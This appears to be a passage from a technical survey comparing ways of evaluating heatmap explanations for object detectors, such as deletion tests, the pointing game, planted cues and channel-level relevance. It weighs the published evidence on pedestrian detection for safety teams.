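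Petsiuk and colleagues compare every candidate box in the altered photograph with the original detection and keep the best match, which they measure as:

similarity = overlap × class agreement × objectness

Overlap is intersection over union. Class agreement is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The engineer leaves out the objectness factor for detectors that don't produce an objectness score. If the best candidate has an overlap of 0.6, a class agreement of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.8, the engineer records their product, 0.46.

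In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) found no formal definition of deletion for detectors and proposed two. The plain version records the highest score of any box of the right class, anywhere in the image. D-Deletion counts only boxes whose overlap with the original box exceeds a threshold, and records 0 if there are none.

The choice matters when people walk close together. Suppose the filler covers the woman completely, and the detector still finds the man with a score and an objectness of 0.90. His box overlaps hers by 0.47.

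| Measure | Value recorded for the woman |
|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.90 |
| Similarity, with full class agreement | 0.42 |
| D-Deletion, overlap above 0.5 | 0 |
| D-Deletion, any overlap | 0.90 |

Only the strict threshold gives the right answer here, but it also records 0 when the woman's own box has merely shrunk to her head and shoulders. *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) accepts any overlap in its insertion test, so in a crowd a neighbour's box could keep the score high.

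Xiang and colleagues plot one curve for the class score and another for the box's overlap. Separate curves suit LRP best because each LRP heatmap explains a single output. A heatmap of the pedestrian score may be faithful and still do badly if the test measures a product that includes the box's position. The engineer should lower the detector's confidence threshold during the test. Otherwise, the recorded score drops to zero as soon as the box's confidence falls below the threshold.

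### The pointing game

The pointing game takes the heatmap's highest-valued pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside the box that annotators drew around the object, or inside the object's annotated outline in a stricter version. The score is the share of objects with a hit. An energy-based version measures how much of the heatmap's total value lies inside the box, much as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did when they compared LRP composites.

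The energy version, which measures the share of the heatmap inside an object's box, depends heavily on the object's size. When Andres and colleagues applied LIME to photographs of a robot workplace, 35% of the heatmap lay inside the boxes of people but only 2% inside those of the robot's gripper. The brightest pixel fell inside the box every time for both.

Gu and colleagues noticed that pointing at the centre of the image scores surprisingly well on ImageNet. They made the pointing game harder by removing the heatmap's weakest values until the rest held a chosen percentage of its total, and counting a hit only if all the remaining values lay inside the object's box. Contrastive LRP did much better than plain LRP at every percentage tested. However, guided backpropagation beat both at high percentages on the classifier VGG-16.

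### What Gu and colleagues measured on classifiers

They also ran a very short deletion test on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image they covered the brightest point of the heatmap with a patch of 9 by 9 pixels, filled with the average colours at that position across the dataset, and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell. These are the average drops:

| Heatmap | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
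|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, equal weights | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On AlexNet, an older, shallower network, the contrast increased the drop by 29% with equal weights and 25% with negated weights. On VGG-16, the gains were only 3.5% and 5.4%. Gu and colleagues take both results as evidence that contrastive heatmaps are more discriminative, but the VGG-16 figures are weak support. The plain gradient also beat LRP on that network, and guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, beat all the other methods.

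The test also assesses only a small part of the heatmap, because a patch of 81 pixels covers about 0.16% of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

A contrastive heatmap also needs a different test. If covering a patch lowers the "pedestrian" and "bicycle" scores equally, the patch counts as a success by the table's criteria, although a heatmap contrasting the two classes should be dark there. Tracking the difference between the two scores would make more sense. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on eight neurons in a hidden layer of VGG-16. For each neuron, they covered the patch ranked highest in its contrastive heatmap, then recorded all eight activations. The activation of the neuron whose patch they had covered often fell the most, and they report similar results for other neurons and patch sizes.

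Otsuki and colleagues later ran full insertion and deletion tests of plain LRP on classifiers. On both ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs, LRP did better at insertion than the gradient method Integrated Gradients, but worse at deletion. On ImageNet, LRP scored 9.5% for insertion and 8.3% for deletion, against 5.2% and 6.2% for Integrated Gradients. On the bird photographs, LRP scored 5.8% and 4.7%, against 2.0% and 1.5%. Otsuki and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single score, which is slightly higher for LRP on both datasets.

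### Comparisons on detectors

Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, D-RISE, makes a heatmap by masking:

1. Generate 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells with about half of them hidden, which the program enlarges to the size of the image and shifts at random.
2. Run the detector on the photograph under each mask.
3. Record the similarity between the original detection and the best match.
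4. Add up the masks, each weighted by its similarity.

Pixels that were visible when the detector still found the woman end up bright. Petsiuk and colleagues tested the method on the detector YOLOv3 with photographs from COCO:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing, box | Pointing, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.456 | 0.730 | 0.520 |
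| Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.405 | 0.523 | 0.421 |
| D-RISE | 0.044 | 0.562 | 0.966 | 0.846 |

D-RISE had an advantage in the deletion and insertion tests because both tests use the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to weight its masks, while the two baselines explained only the class probability. The plain gradient still almost matched D-RISE on deletion, although Petsiuk and colleagues say that the gradient's heatmaps cannot explain a particular detection.

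*ODAM* multiplies each cell of an inner feature map by the smoothed gradient of the chosen output, adds up the channels and keeps the positive totals. Its comparison used FCOS, a one-stage detector, and included only objects that the detector had boxed with an overlap above 0.9:

| Method | Deletion (%) | Insertion (%) | Pointing, box (%) | Energy in box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.8 | 36.8 | 26.7 | 20.7 |
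| D-RISE | 73.4 | 43.4 | 82.6 | 17.4 |
| ODAM | 72.7 | 50.3 | 91.9 | 73.1 |
| ODAM, retrained detector | 74.5 | 46.7 | 93.3 | 79.6 |

ODAM clearly outperforms D-RISE on insertion, but its lead on deletion is negligible. On CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes labelled only with people, D-RISE's pointing accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. *ODAM* attributes this to the class probabilities, which carry less information when there are few classes. With a single class, the class agreement in D-RISE's formula is always 1. D-RISE may therefore work less well for a pedestrian-only detector than it does on COCO.

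Andres and colleagues replaced the random grid with masks that follow the edges in the photograph, at several scales, and called the result D-MFPP. They tested it with YOLOv8 in two robot workplaces. In one, a person works beside a robot arm, and the data consist of 96 photographs, 18 of them for testing. In the other, an arm assembles battery kits, and there are only seven photographs, all of which they used. With 5,000 masks, the results were:

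| Method | D-Deletion, person and robot | D-Deletion, batteries |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.0438 | 0.0431 |
| D-MFPP | 0.0469 | 0.0427 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. Elsewhere the same paper reports a score of 0.0344 for D-RISE on the battery photographs, also with 5,000 masks, so its two scores for D-RISE differ by more than the scores for D-RISE and D-MFPP do. D-MFPP did score better than D-RISE with only 500 masks, at 0.0505 against 0.0702 for the person and robot, and 0.0708 against 0.0783 for the batteries.

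The study's evidence is stronger for D-Deletion than for D-MFPP. The kit photographs show several individual batteries side by side. For these batteries, D-RISE scored 0.621 on plain deletion, which suggests a poor heatmap, but 0.031 on D-Deletion. The plain score stayed high because the detector could still detect the other batteries.

D-CRISP combines random masks with edge-following ones. Andres and Del Ser compared it with other masking methods on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, again with YOLOv8. D-RISE did worst, with a D-Deletion score of 0.228. D-MFPP scored 0.118, and D-CRISP scored 0.119 when a quarter of its masks were random. About 30% of the detections were people. When every class counted equally, D-RISE scored 0.101, D-MFPP 0.075 and D-CRISP 0.071, which put D-CRISP ahead of D-MFPP. These results are much stronger evidence against D-RISE than the robot photographs are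 for it.

The most recent of these comparisons, by Xiang and colleagues, covers five detection transformers. It includes VPS, a masking method that divides the image into 50 regions, and their own EIVE, which reads the attention weights. On Deformable DETR, with COCO photographs, they found:

| Method | Class deletion | Class insertion | Pointing, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.332 | 0.273 | 0.751 |
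| D-RISE | 0.320 | 0.270 | 0.690 |
| VPS | 0.314 | 0.310 | 0.332 |
| EIVE | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.996 |

VPS has the best deletion score of the four methods and by far the worst pointing score, so an engineer who ran only one of these tests could rank it first or last, depending on the test.

None of these comparisons includes LRP. Petsiuk et al. and Andres et al. mention it only as related work, although Andres et al. trace the deletion test to the paper that introduced LRP. LRP's scores on classifiers are a poor substitute for scores on detectors, because they depend on the propagation rules and the network, and detectors add the problem of telling neighbouring objects apart.

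The comparisons also leave out most of the failures that matter for safety. *ODAM* selected well-placed boxes, Andres and Del Ser kept only detections with confidence above 0.7, and Xiang and colleagues kept only correct detections. A method that explains confident, correct detections well may do worse on a missed pedestrian, which the detector gave a low score.

### Computing cost

The methods differ far more in speed than in their deletion scores:

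| Method | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, on a processor | 30 s | One heatmap for VGG-16, in Gu and colleagues |
| LRP, on a graphics card | 0.18 s | The same |
| ODAM | About 2 ms | One detection by FCOS, in *ODAM* |
| ODAM | 0.17 to 0.25 s | One object, detection transformers, in Xiang and colleagues |
| EIVE | 0.04 to 0.08 s | The same |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | 18 to 56 s | The same |
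| VPS | 63 to 118 s | The same |

Gu and colleagues had to write their own GPU version of LRP because the original code ran only on a CPU. The run time they measured is for a classifier on an old GPU, but Dreyer and colleagues' figure for detectors, on the order of seconds, is still well below that of the masking methods. Adding a contrast takes little extra time if the other classes supply it, since one backward pass from a combined seed is then enough.

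D-RISE needs less computation per object in busy scenes because it can explain every detection in a photograph from the same set of masked runs. It can also reuse its random masks for every photograph, whereas edge-following masks must be made for each one. Using fewer masks saves time but lowers quality. When Andres and Del Ser reduced the number from 5,000 to 500, D-RISE's pointing accuracy fell from 0.911 to 0.736, and D-CRISP's from 0.974 to 0.915.

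The speed of an explanation method determines how many detections a safety team can examine. Petsiuk and colleagues needed 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, so 10,000 video frames would take eight days on one graphics card. Producing one heatmap per frame would take half an hour at 0.18 seconds each. Testing the heatmaps takes additional computing time whatever the method, because a deletion curve with 100 steps needs 100 runs of the detector for every box.

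### Problems with altered photographs

A photograph half covered in black is unlike anything in the training data. If the detector's score falls, the cover may have hidden evidence the detector needed, or the drop may only reflect how unusual the image is. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that this shift from the training data makes deletion and insertion scores unreliable and often leads them to rank poor heatmaps above better ones.

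The robot photographs seem to show the effect. Each picture of the shared workplace contains at most one gripper, so the plain deletion and D-Deletion scores for the gripper should be close. With D-RISE heatmaps, the scores were 0.278 and 0.006. The detector must often have returned a "gripper" box that barely matched the real gripper's position, most likely because it found false grippers in the damaged pictures. Andres and colleagues describe the differences on these photographs as minor, which is hard to reconcile with those two scores.

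This matters for LRP because its heatmaps are often speckled. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels of a speckled heatmap scatters fine specks of filler over the image, which could lower the detector's score wherever they fall. That might be why the plain gradient did so well on deletion in Petsiuk and colleagues' test, and why Integrated Gradients beat LRP on deletion but not on insertion. An engineer can check for this by shifting the heatmap sideways, so that the same speckle is in the wrong place, and repeating the test. If the shifted heatmap does nearly as well, the deletion score is weak evidence that the original heatmap marks the right pixels. Covering small regions instead of single pixels should also reduce the effect.

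The filler's colour can decide which heatmap wins. Suppose one heatmap ranks the woman's dark coat first and another ranks her white shopping bag first. A black filler leaves her dark silhouette almost intact, and a white filler leaves the bag much as it was:

| Filler | Score with the coat covered | Score with the bag covered | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.60 | Heatmap that ranks the bag first |
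| White | 0.30 | 0.88 | Heatmap that ranks the coat first |

There is no agreed filler. Gu and colleagues used average colours, *ODAM* used random values, and Yamauchi and colleagues mention black and blurring. It would be sensible to repeat the test with several fillers and trust a ranking only if it holds for all of them. Insertion has a similar problem, because it requires choosing a starting picture.

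Deleting pixels in order of their individual values can also miss evidence that works in combination. Yamauchi and colleagues note that the highest-ranked patches may duplicate one another, so they may not be the most informative group. Their method, VX-CODE, instead adds at each step the patch that most improves the detection given the patches already chosen. It improves insertion and deletion scores by up to about 19%, but this gain is partly expected because the method selects patches by almost the same quantity that the tests measure.

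Scores from different detectors are not comparable either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that insertion and deletion curves from two models can be compared directly only if the models' outputs have the same calibration, so that a given score means the same chance of being right. D-RISE's published deletion scores range from 0.04 for YOLOv3 to 0.77 for DETR, and much of that range probably comes from differences in the detectors, the fillers and the ways of tracking the box. A supplier's reported deletion score of 0.1 therefore can't be interpreted without another method's score from the same test.

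### When the evidence lies outside the box

The pointing game does not require altering photographs, but it assumes that the detector relies on the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats the test as a measure of plausibility because the test compares the heatmap with what people marked. Petsiuk and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own pointing scores.

For the detector that relied on the zebra stripes, the pointing game counts a heatmap that is brightest on the pedestrian's coat as a hit and one that is brightest on the stripes outside her box as a miss. It therefore gives the better score to the heatmap that would mislead the engineer. The deletion test would probably rank the other heatmap higher, because covering the stripes sharply lowers the detector's score.

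The retrained detector in *ODAM* shows a milder version of this conflict. After extra training that encouraged each heatmap to stay on its own object, both pointing measures improved but deletion and insertion got worse. *ODAM* describes a trade-off between faithfulness and telling objects apart, since a heatmap that separates objects well leaves out context. The retraining also changed the detector, so some of the difference may come from calibration.

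A high pointing score is also easy to get. A program that put a single bright dot in the middle of each detected box would score close to 100% on correct detections, above D-RISE's 96.6%, without using any information about how the network reached its output. Dreyer and colleagues found LRP heatmaps that mostly resemble the box, and these could score well for the same reason.

The pointing game is still useful for catching heatmaps of the wrong object. Grad-CAM scored only 26.7% in *ODAM*'s comparison largely because it highlights every person in the photograph, even when the heatmap is meant to explain the detection of just one. But a miss can also mean that the detector relies on something outside the box, and the score is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know beforehand what the detector relies on, so Petsiuk and colleagues also trained a detector on photographs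 with markers placed beside the objects.

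## Tests in which the cause of the detection is known

A researcher can know the cause of a detection by training the detector on photographs in which an artificial mark always accompanies one class. If the detector comes to rely on the mark, the researcher knows before computing any heatmap that a faithful one must show it. Deletion tests do not provide this certainty, because the score may fall only because the deletion damaged the picture. The pointing game assumes that the object is the cause.

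After planting the mark, the researcher has to check that the detector uses it, by adding it to test pictures or removing it and seeing whether the output changes. A detector may ignore the mark if the object is easy to recognise without it, and a heatmap that leaves the mark dark is then correct. The same check can establish a cause that nobody planted, such as a dog beside a frisbee.

### Dots on fire hydrants and stop signs

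Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot on the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in the COCO photographs, and a yellow dot on the top right corner of every stop sign's box. They trained YOLOv3 on these pictures for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on photographs without dots. Average precision, the standard measure of detector accuracy, fell by a relative 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs. It did not fall for the other classes.

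So the detector used the dots but could still recognise most hydrants without them. Part of the drop may come from badly placed boxes, since a dot that always sits on a corner makes that corner easy to locate.

The researchers then moved the blue dot around in test photographs. On an empty background, the dot could trigger a false "fire hydrant" detection, and the heatmap from D-RISE, their masking method, was bright on the dot. When they placed the dot inside a hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower. In a picture with a yellow dot, the detector found the real stop sign but also reported a blue sign beneath it as a second stop sign. The heatmap highlighted the dot for the false detection but not for the real sign.

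Those two heatmaps suggest that D-RISE does not simply highlight anything conspicuous. Erasing the dot and running the detector again would confirm this if the false detection disappeared and the detection of the real sign remained.

The experiment is weaker as a measurement because Petsiuk and colleagues presented example heatmaps without scoring whether they revealed the dot. In one example, the detector labelled a hydrant "bottle". They attribute this error to the dot in the figure caption, but to the similar tops of hydrants and bottles in the main text. Without a scoring rule, either explanation can count as a success. A simple rule would be to count the false alarms in which the heatmap's brightest region covers the dot, and to repeat the count with a detector trained without dots. They did not run LRP on the marked photographs, so the result is not evidence for or against LRP.

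They also averaged heatmaps over a whole class by cropping each detection with its surroundings, resizing the crops to a common size and taking the mean. The average for fire hydrants had an obvious bright patch in the top left corner, which an engineer could notice without knowing about the dots. But the dot was in the same position relative to every box. The stripes of a zebra crossing may lie below a pedestrian in one photograph and to the left in the next, so averaging could blur them until they are barely visible.

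Averaging the heatmaps revealed a cue that nobody had planted. The heatmaps for "sink" were bright above the box, which led Petsiuk and colleagues to realise that the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. They also clustered the heatmaps of each class, a technique that had exposed a classifier's reliance on a watermark in Pascal VOC. They found no such anomaly on COCO, which could mean that there was none or that the clustering missed it.

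### Following one channel at a time

An LRP heatmap shows where relevance ended up but not which features the network found there. Concept relevance propagation separates the features. It relies on the fact that a convolutional layer produces a stack of maps, or channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Dreyer and colleagues adapted it to two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and to two segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. For a detector it works like this:

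1. Place the seed on one class score of one box and propagate relevance down to a chosen layer.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions in the image, which gives one number per channel.
3. Keep the relevance of one channel and set the rest to zero.
4. Continue down to the pixels with the usual propagation rules.
5. Collect the training pictures in which that channel received the most relevance, and crop them to the part that mattered, so that a person can work out what the channel responds to.

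Suppose the woman's score of 2.3 reaches a layer where a channel for human outlines receives 1.4, one for stripes 0.6 and one for bags 0.3. Propagating only the 0.6 further back gives a heatmap that should highlight the crossing. Since the backward pass is linear, the three channel heatmaps add up to the ordinary one, provided no skip connection bypasses the layer.

In one example, the ordinary heatmap for a sheep marked its head and the middle of its body. The two most relevant channels responded to bright fur and to a face seen from the front with ears sticking out.

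### Switching channels off

To check whether the channel relevances are faithful, Dreyer and colleagues ran a deletion test inside the network, which they call concept flipping. They ranked the channels in a layer by relevance, set their outputs to zero from the top of the ranking down, and recorded how far the raw class score fell. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every channel at zero and restoring the most relevant ones first. They used 100 randomly chosen predictions per network and averaged the results over about 20 layers. Higher is better in both tests:

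| Ranking by | YOLOv5, switching off | YOLOv5, restoring | YOLOv6, switching off | YOLOv6, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 2.43 | 2.79 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 2.07 | 2.63 | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| LRP, positive-weights rule | 1.89 | 2.49 | 1.23 | 1.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.81 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Activation | 1.49 | 2.17 | 0.82 | 1.14 |

Activation, the strength of a channel's response, does worst because a channel can respond strongly to something that belongs to another object. LRP does better than Grad-CAM on both detectors, but not on every network. On the segmentation network DeepLabV3+, Grad-CAM scored 3.79 in the switching-off test and LRP's epsilon rule scored 3.25.

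This is direct evidence about LRP on detectors, which the published comparisons of pixel heatmaps do not provide. However, it concerns the ranking of channels, and a method could rank them correctly but still place their relevance on the wrong part of the photograph. Setting a channel to zero can also put the network into a state that no real image produces, as can placing a black patch on a photograph.

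According to their appendix, Dreyer and colleagues generally drew their heatmaps with the flat rule in the first convolutional layer and the positive-weights rule in the others, because this gives the least noise. For YOLOv6 they used the gamma rule instead. Yet the positive-weights rule did worst of the three LRP rules on YOLOv5, and by the rank-one argument, the fine detail of heatmaps made with it should depend little on where the backward pass started. It seems reasonable to trust those heatmaps for the rough location of a feature but not for its outline.

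Inspecting channels also takes a lot of work. With the gamma rule, covering 80% of the relevance required 41.0% of the channels in YOLOv5 and 18.1% in YOLOv6. In a layer with 512 channels, 18.1% is about 93, which is too many to inspect for each detection, so an engineer needs a way to pick out the suspicious ones.

### Context scores and background sensitivity

Dreyer and colleagues defined a context score as the share of a channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object's box. If the stripe channel's positive relevance in the woman's heatmap totals 0.6, with 0.45 outside her box, the score for that detection is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. They averaged the score over the 15 detections of a class in which the channel was most relevant.

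An engineer has to compute the score for each class separately. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responded to a wavy texture that appeared in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats, so its relevance falls largely inside the box of a bird but outside the box of a boat. Activation is also a poor substitute for relevance here. A channel for the spotted skin of giraffes responds to every giraffe in the picture, so most of its response may fall outside any one giraffe's box and be counted as context.

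High context scores should belong to channels that depend on the background. To test this, the researchers replaced the background with grey, a random colour, grey noise or coloured noise, each at full and at half strength, on 60 randomly chosen detections. They then measured how much the channel's relevance changed:

sensitivity = |R − R′| / max(|R|, |R′|)

Here R is the channel's relevance in the original photograph and R′ is its relevance after the change. If the stripe channel's relevance drops from 0.6 to 0.15, its sensitivity is 0.75, which matches its context score exactly. The final figure for a channel is an average over detections that gives more weight to those with more relevance.

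The correlations below cover all four networks together. The error is the root mean square difference between context score and sensitivity, in percentage points:

| Source of the context score | Correlation | Error, YOLOv5 | Error, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 69.4% | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| LRP, inner layer | 66.8% | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Activation | 65.1% | 37.7 | 41.4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 43.0% | 25.5 | 25.7 |
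| Spatially sensitive Grad-CAM | 40.1% | 28.9 | 23.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The LRP row uses the coarse relevance map at the inner layer, before the backward pass reaches the pixels, rather than the ordinary pixel heatmap. Continuing the pass to the pixels clearly helps on YOLOv5 but barely helps on YOLOv6. Activation correlates with sensitivity almost as well as relevance does, but its error is large because it greatly overestimates context. Even the best correlation, 0.694, leaves about half of the variation in sensitivity unexplained, since its square is 0.48.

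The large gap between LRP and Grad-CAM is somewhat suspect because LRP relevance appears on both sides of the comparison. The context score measures where a channel's relevance lies, and the sensitivity measures how much that relevance changes. Grad-CAM was therefore tested on how well it predicted changes in LRP relevance. The researchers also used relevance to choose which 50 channels to test per class and which detections to test them on.

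More importantly for safety, the comparison leaves out the detector's score. A channel's relevance could collapse when the background changes while other channels compensate, leaving the woman's score at 0.91. Comparing context scores with the change in the class score would address the engineer's question more directly.

### The frisbee and the surfboard

Dreyer and colleagues examined class scores in a few specific cases. They noticed that YOLOv6's detections of frisbees drew on channels that respond to features of dogs. When they replaced the dog in one photograph with background, the detector missed the frisbee. They also switched off the dog channels and ran the detector on unedited photographs. The raw frisbee score fell by about 6% in pictures with a dog and did not change significantly in pictures without one.

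The comparison between pictures with and without a dog is good evidence that the channels do what their names suggest. But the effects of the two interventions differ greatly in size. A 6% fall would take a raw score of 2.3 to 2.16 and the final score from 0.91 to 0.90, which is too small a drop to explain a missed frisbee. Other channels may also have carried evidence from the dog, or the score in that photograph may already have been close to the threshold. The retouching could also have damaged the area around the frisbee. Painting out an equally large patch elsewhere in the photograph would help to rule that out.

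Dreyer and colleagues made a similar comparison between surfboards and people. Switching off "person" channels hurt surfboard detection more than switching off "surfboard" channels hurt person detection. This may be because surfboards appear with a person 97% of the time in the training photographs, while people appear with a surfboard only 5% of the time. They show four pictures in which switching off three of 512 channels made the detector stop detecting the surfboard, but they do not report how often this happened.

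Co-occurrence rates are easy to compute from existing annotations, so a safety team could use them to decide which cues to test first. If 97% of the training pedestrians were on zebra crossings, the team should test the detector on retouched photographs whatever the heatmaps look like. However, this only works for cues that are labelled, and COCO has no class for zebra crossings.

#### Why an ordinary heatmap can miss the dog

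An ordinary heatmap that mostly resembles the box can still contain context that is hard to see. If a frisbee receives 94% of the relevance and a dog with ten times its area receives 6%, the dog is less than a hundredth as bright per pixel and would look like background on the usual colour scale. Adding up the relevance in each region would reveal the dog's 6%, and so would a heatmap of the dog channels alone.

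The positive-weights rule may partly cause the box-like picture, and a composite that keeps negative contributions might produce a less box-like one. Dreyer and colleagues do not test whether it would.

Treating each channel as one concept has limits. The channel for wavy texture responds to water, feathers and blankets, and the evidence for "dog" is probably spread over many channels, so switching off three may understate how much the detector relies on dogs. Dreyer and colleagues chose single channels to get the finest possible detail, and note that one could use combinations instead. Someone also has to name each channel by looking at pictures, and may choose a name that is too simple.

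### Cues that the examiner does not suspect

Petsiuk and colleagues knew about the dots, and Dreyer and colleagues looked at the channels before choosing which to switch off. An engineer examining a new detector usually has no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three cues in the training pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The pictures were X-rays of knees, X-rays of hands (which the network sorted by bone age) and photographs of dogs (which it sorted by breed).

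They also verified that the networks used the cues. They added the cue to pictures that a network had not assigned to the cue's class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They considered a network reliant if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

Then they compared heatmaps with an ideal picture in which only the tag was bright, using the similarity measure SSIM. A good method should score high on the reliant network and low on the normal one, which ignores the tag:

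| Method | Hands, reliant | Hands, normal | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, there was at least a gap between the SSIM scores for the network that relied on the tag and the one that ignored it. On the dog images, the gap almost vanished, and the plain gradient resembled the ideal picture more when the network ignored the tag. A bright tag was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on it. SSIM may overrate pictures that are mostly dark, but that should affect both networks alike. For the blurred background, the methods struggled even when the examiner knew what to look for.

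To imitate an examiner who does not know about the cue, Adebayo and colleagues gave both networks pictures without it and compared the two sets of heatmaps. If the heatmaps were nearly identical, the examiner would have no warning. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity score was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. By the researchers' rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so those heatmaps did differ, and the conclusion that no method gives a warning seems stronger than the scores support. It probably still holds in practice, because an engineer has no normal network for comparison and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. Similarly, heatmaps of pedestrians on plain asphalt cannot show that a detector relies on zebra stripes.

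They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
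| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names in advance. Heatmaps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier, even after a warning. Only the people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or detectors. In their tests, guided backpropagation was generally the most prone to false alarms. It discards negative terms much as the positive-weights rule does, so LRP with that rule might well have the same weakness. It is not known how a composite or a contrastive heatmap would perform.

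*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation, including heatmaps. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, since explanations of reliant and normal networks can differ measurably even when a person cannot tell from one network's heatmaps that something is wrong.

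Another approach, *SpurLens* (2025), starts from a list of possible cues instead of a heatmap. It looks for spurious cues that language models with image input rely on. Large language models first generate a list of things that often accompany a class, and an object detector then ranks photographs of that class by whether each thing is present. More frequent failures on photographs without the cue suggest that the model relies on it. People checked the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked photographs for 20 COCO classes and 25 ImageNet classes, and they mostly agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present.

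A safety team could adapt this to pedestrians by listing crossings, kerbs, traffic lights and prams, and comparing the miss rate with and without each. The procedure needs no access to the network's internals, and it measures missed pedestrians directly. However, it can only find cues on the list, and a difference in miss rates may have another cause, since roads without crossings may also be darker or have faster traffic. Heatmaps summed over regions, or averaged over a class as with the sink and its tap, could suggest cues missing from the list, and the team could then test each one with retouched photographs.

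## Reports from applied systems and studies of people who read the maps

In an applied system nobody has planted the cue, so a team that sees something odd in a heatmap must determine whether the detector has a fault and whether to retrain it. The most useful reports would name a hazard, count how often heatmaps exposed a fault, and measure whether changing the detector removed the fault. Demonstrations, in which researchers choose revealing images, provide less evidence. Tsunakawa and colleagues' analysis of two SSD errors was a demonstration, as are several later applications.

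### Demonstrations in a factory, a hospital and a street

In *Object detection characteristics in a learning factory environment using YOLOv8* (2025), Schneidereit, Gohrenz and Breuß trained detectors to find small cylinders in a working model of a production line. The cylinders came in 15 colours and materials, and some closely resembled parts of the factory. The paper mentions quality control as a use for such systems but does not examine a particular hazard.

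Schneidereit and colleagues trained 92 models but show LRP heatmaps for only one photograph, from two of the models. They used Theocharis's package, so the earlier doubt about its epsilon setting applies here too. The photograph shows a red acrylic cylinder, which the detector found with a confidence of about 96%. The smaller model's heatmap also marked a red connecting piece and part of a red wall to the left of the cylinder. They could not explain why it did not mark the connecting piece on the right, or why it marked something in the top right corner. The larger model's heatmap had sharper outlines but also some new markings.

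They conclude that red parts of the background seem to influence the detector. Their accuracy results give this some support, since the detector was least accurate on the black cylinder, in a factory full of black parts, and also did poorly on the red ones. But it did better on the grey plastic cylinder, even though that stood on a grey base plate, so colour can't be the only cause.

The researchers could have tested the conclusion directly by recolouring the red wall in the photograph and running the detector again. They had also photographed every cylinder in the same positions and under the same light, so they could have computed a heatmap for the blue cylinder's detector on the matching photograph. If the red wall had been bright in that heatmap too, its brightness would have had little to do with the cylinder's colour. They ran neither test, and they did not change the detector in response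 to the heatmaps.

In *Applying Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation on U-Net Architectures*, Weinberger, Fröhler and colleagues (2025) use LRP to explain U-Net, which is a segmentation network rather than a detector. They have regulated uses in mind, and name medicine and transport as fields where a wrong decision can lead to deaths and where AI still has difficulty meeting the regulations. They demonstrate LRP on finding fibres in a reinforced plastic, pedestrians in street scenes, and lungs in medical images. The abstract gives no count of faults found and mentions no change to a network.

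The method starts the backward pass from the whole output image at once. This is efficient, but because the backward pass is linear, the result is the sum of the heatmaps for all the output pixels. If the picture shows a woman on a crossing and a man beside her, the heatmap mixes the evidence for both. An engineer who wants to know why the network missed her legs would need to start the pass from the pixels for her legs alone.

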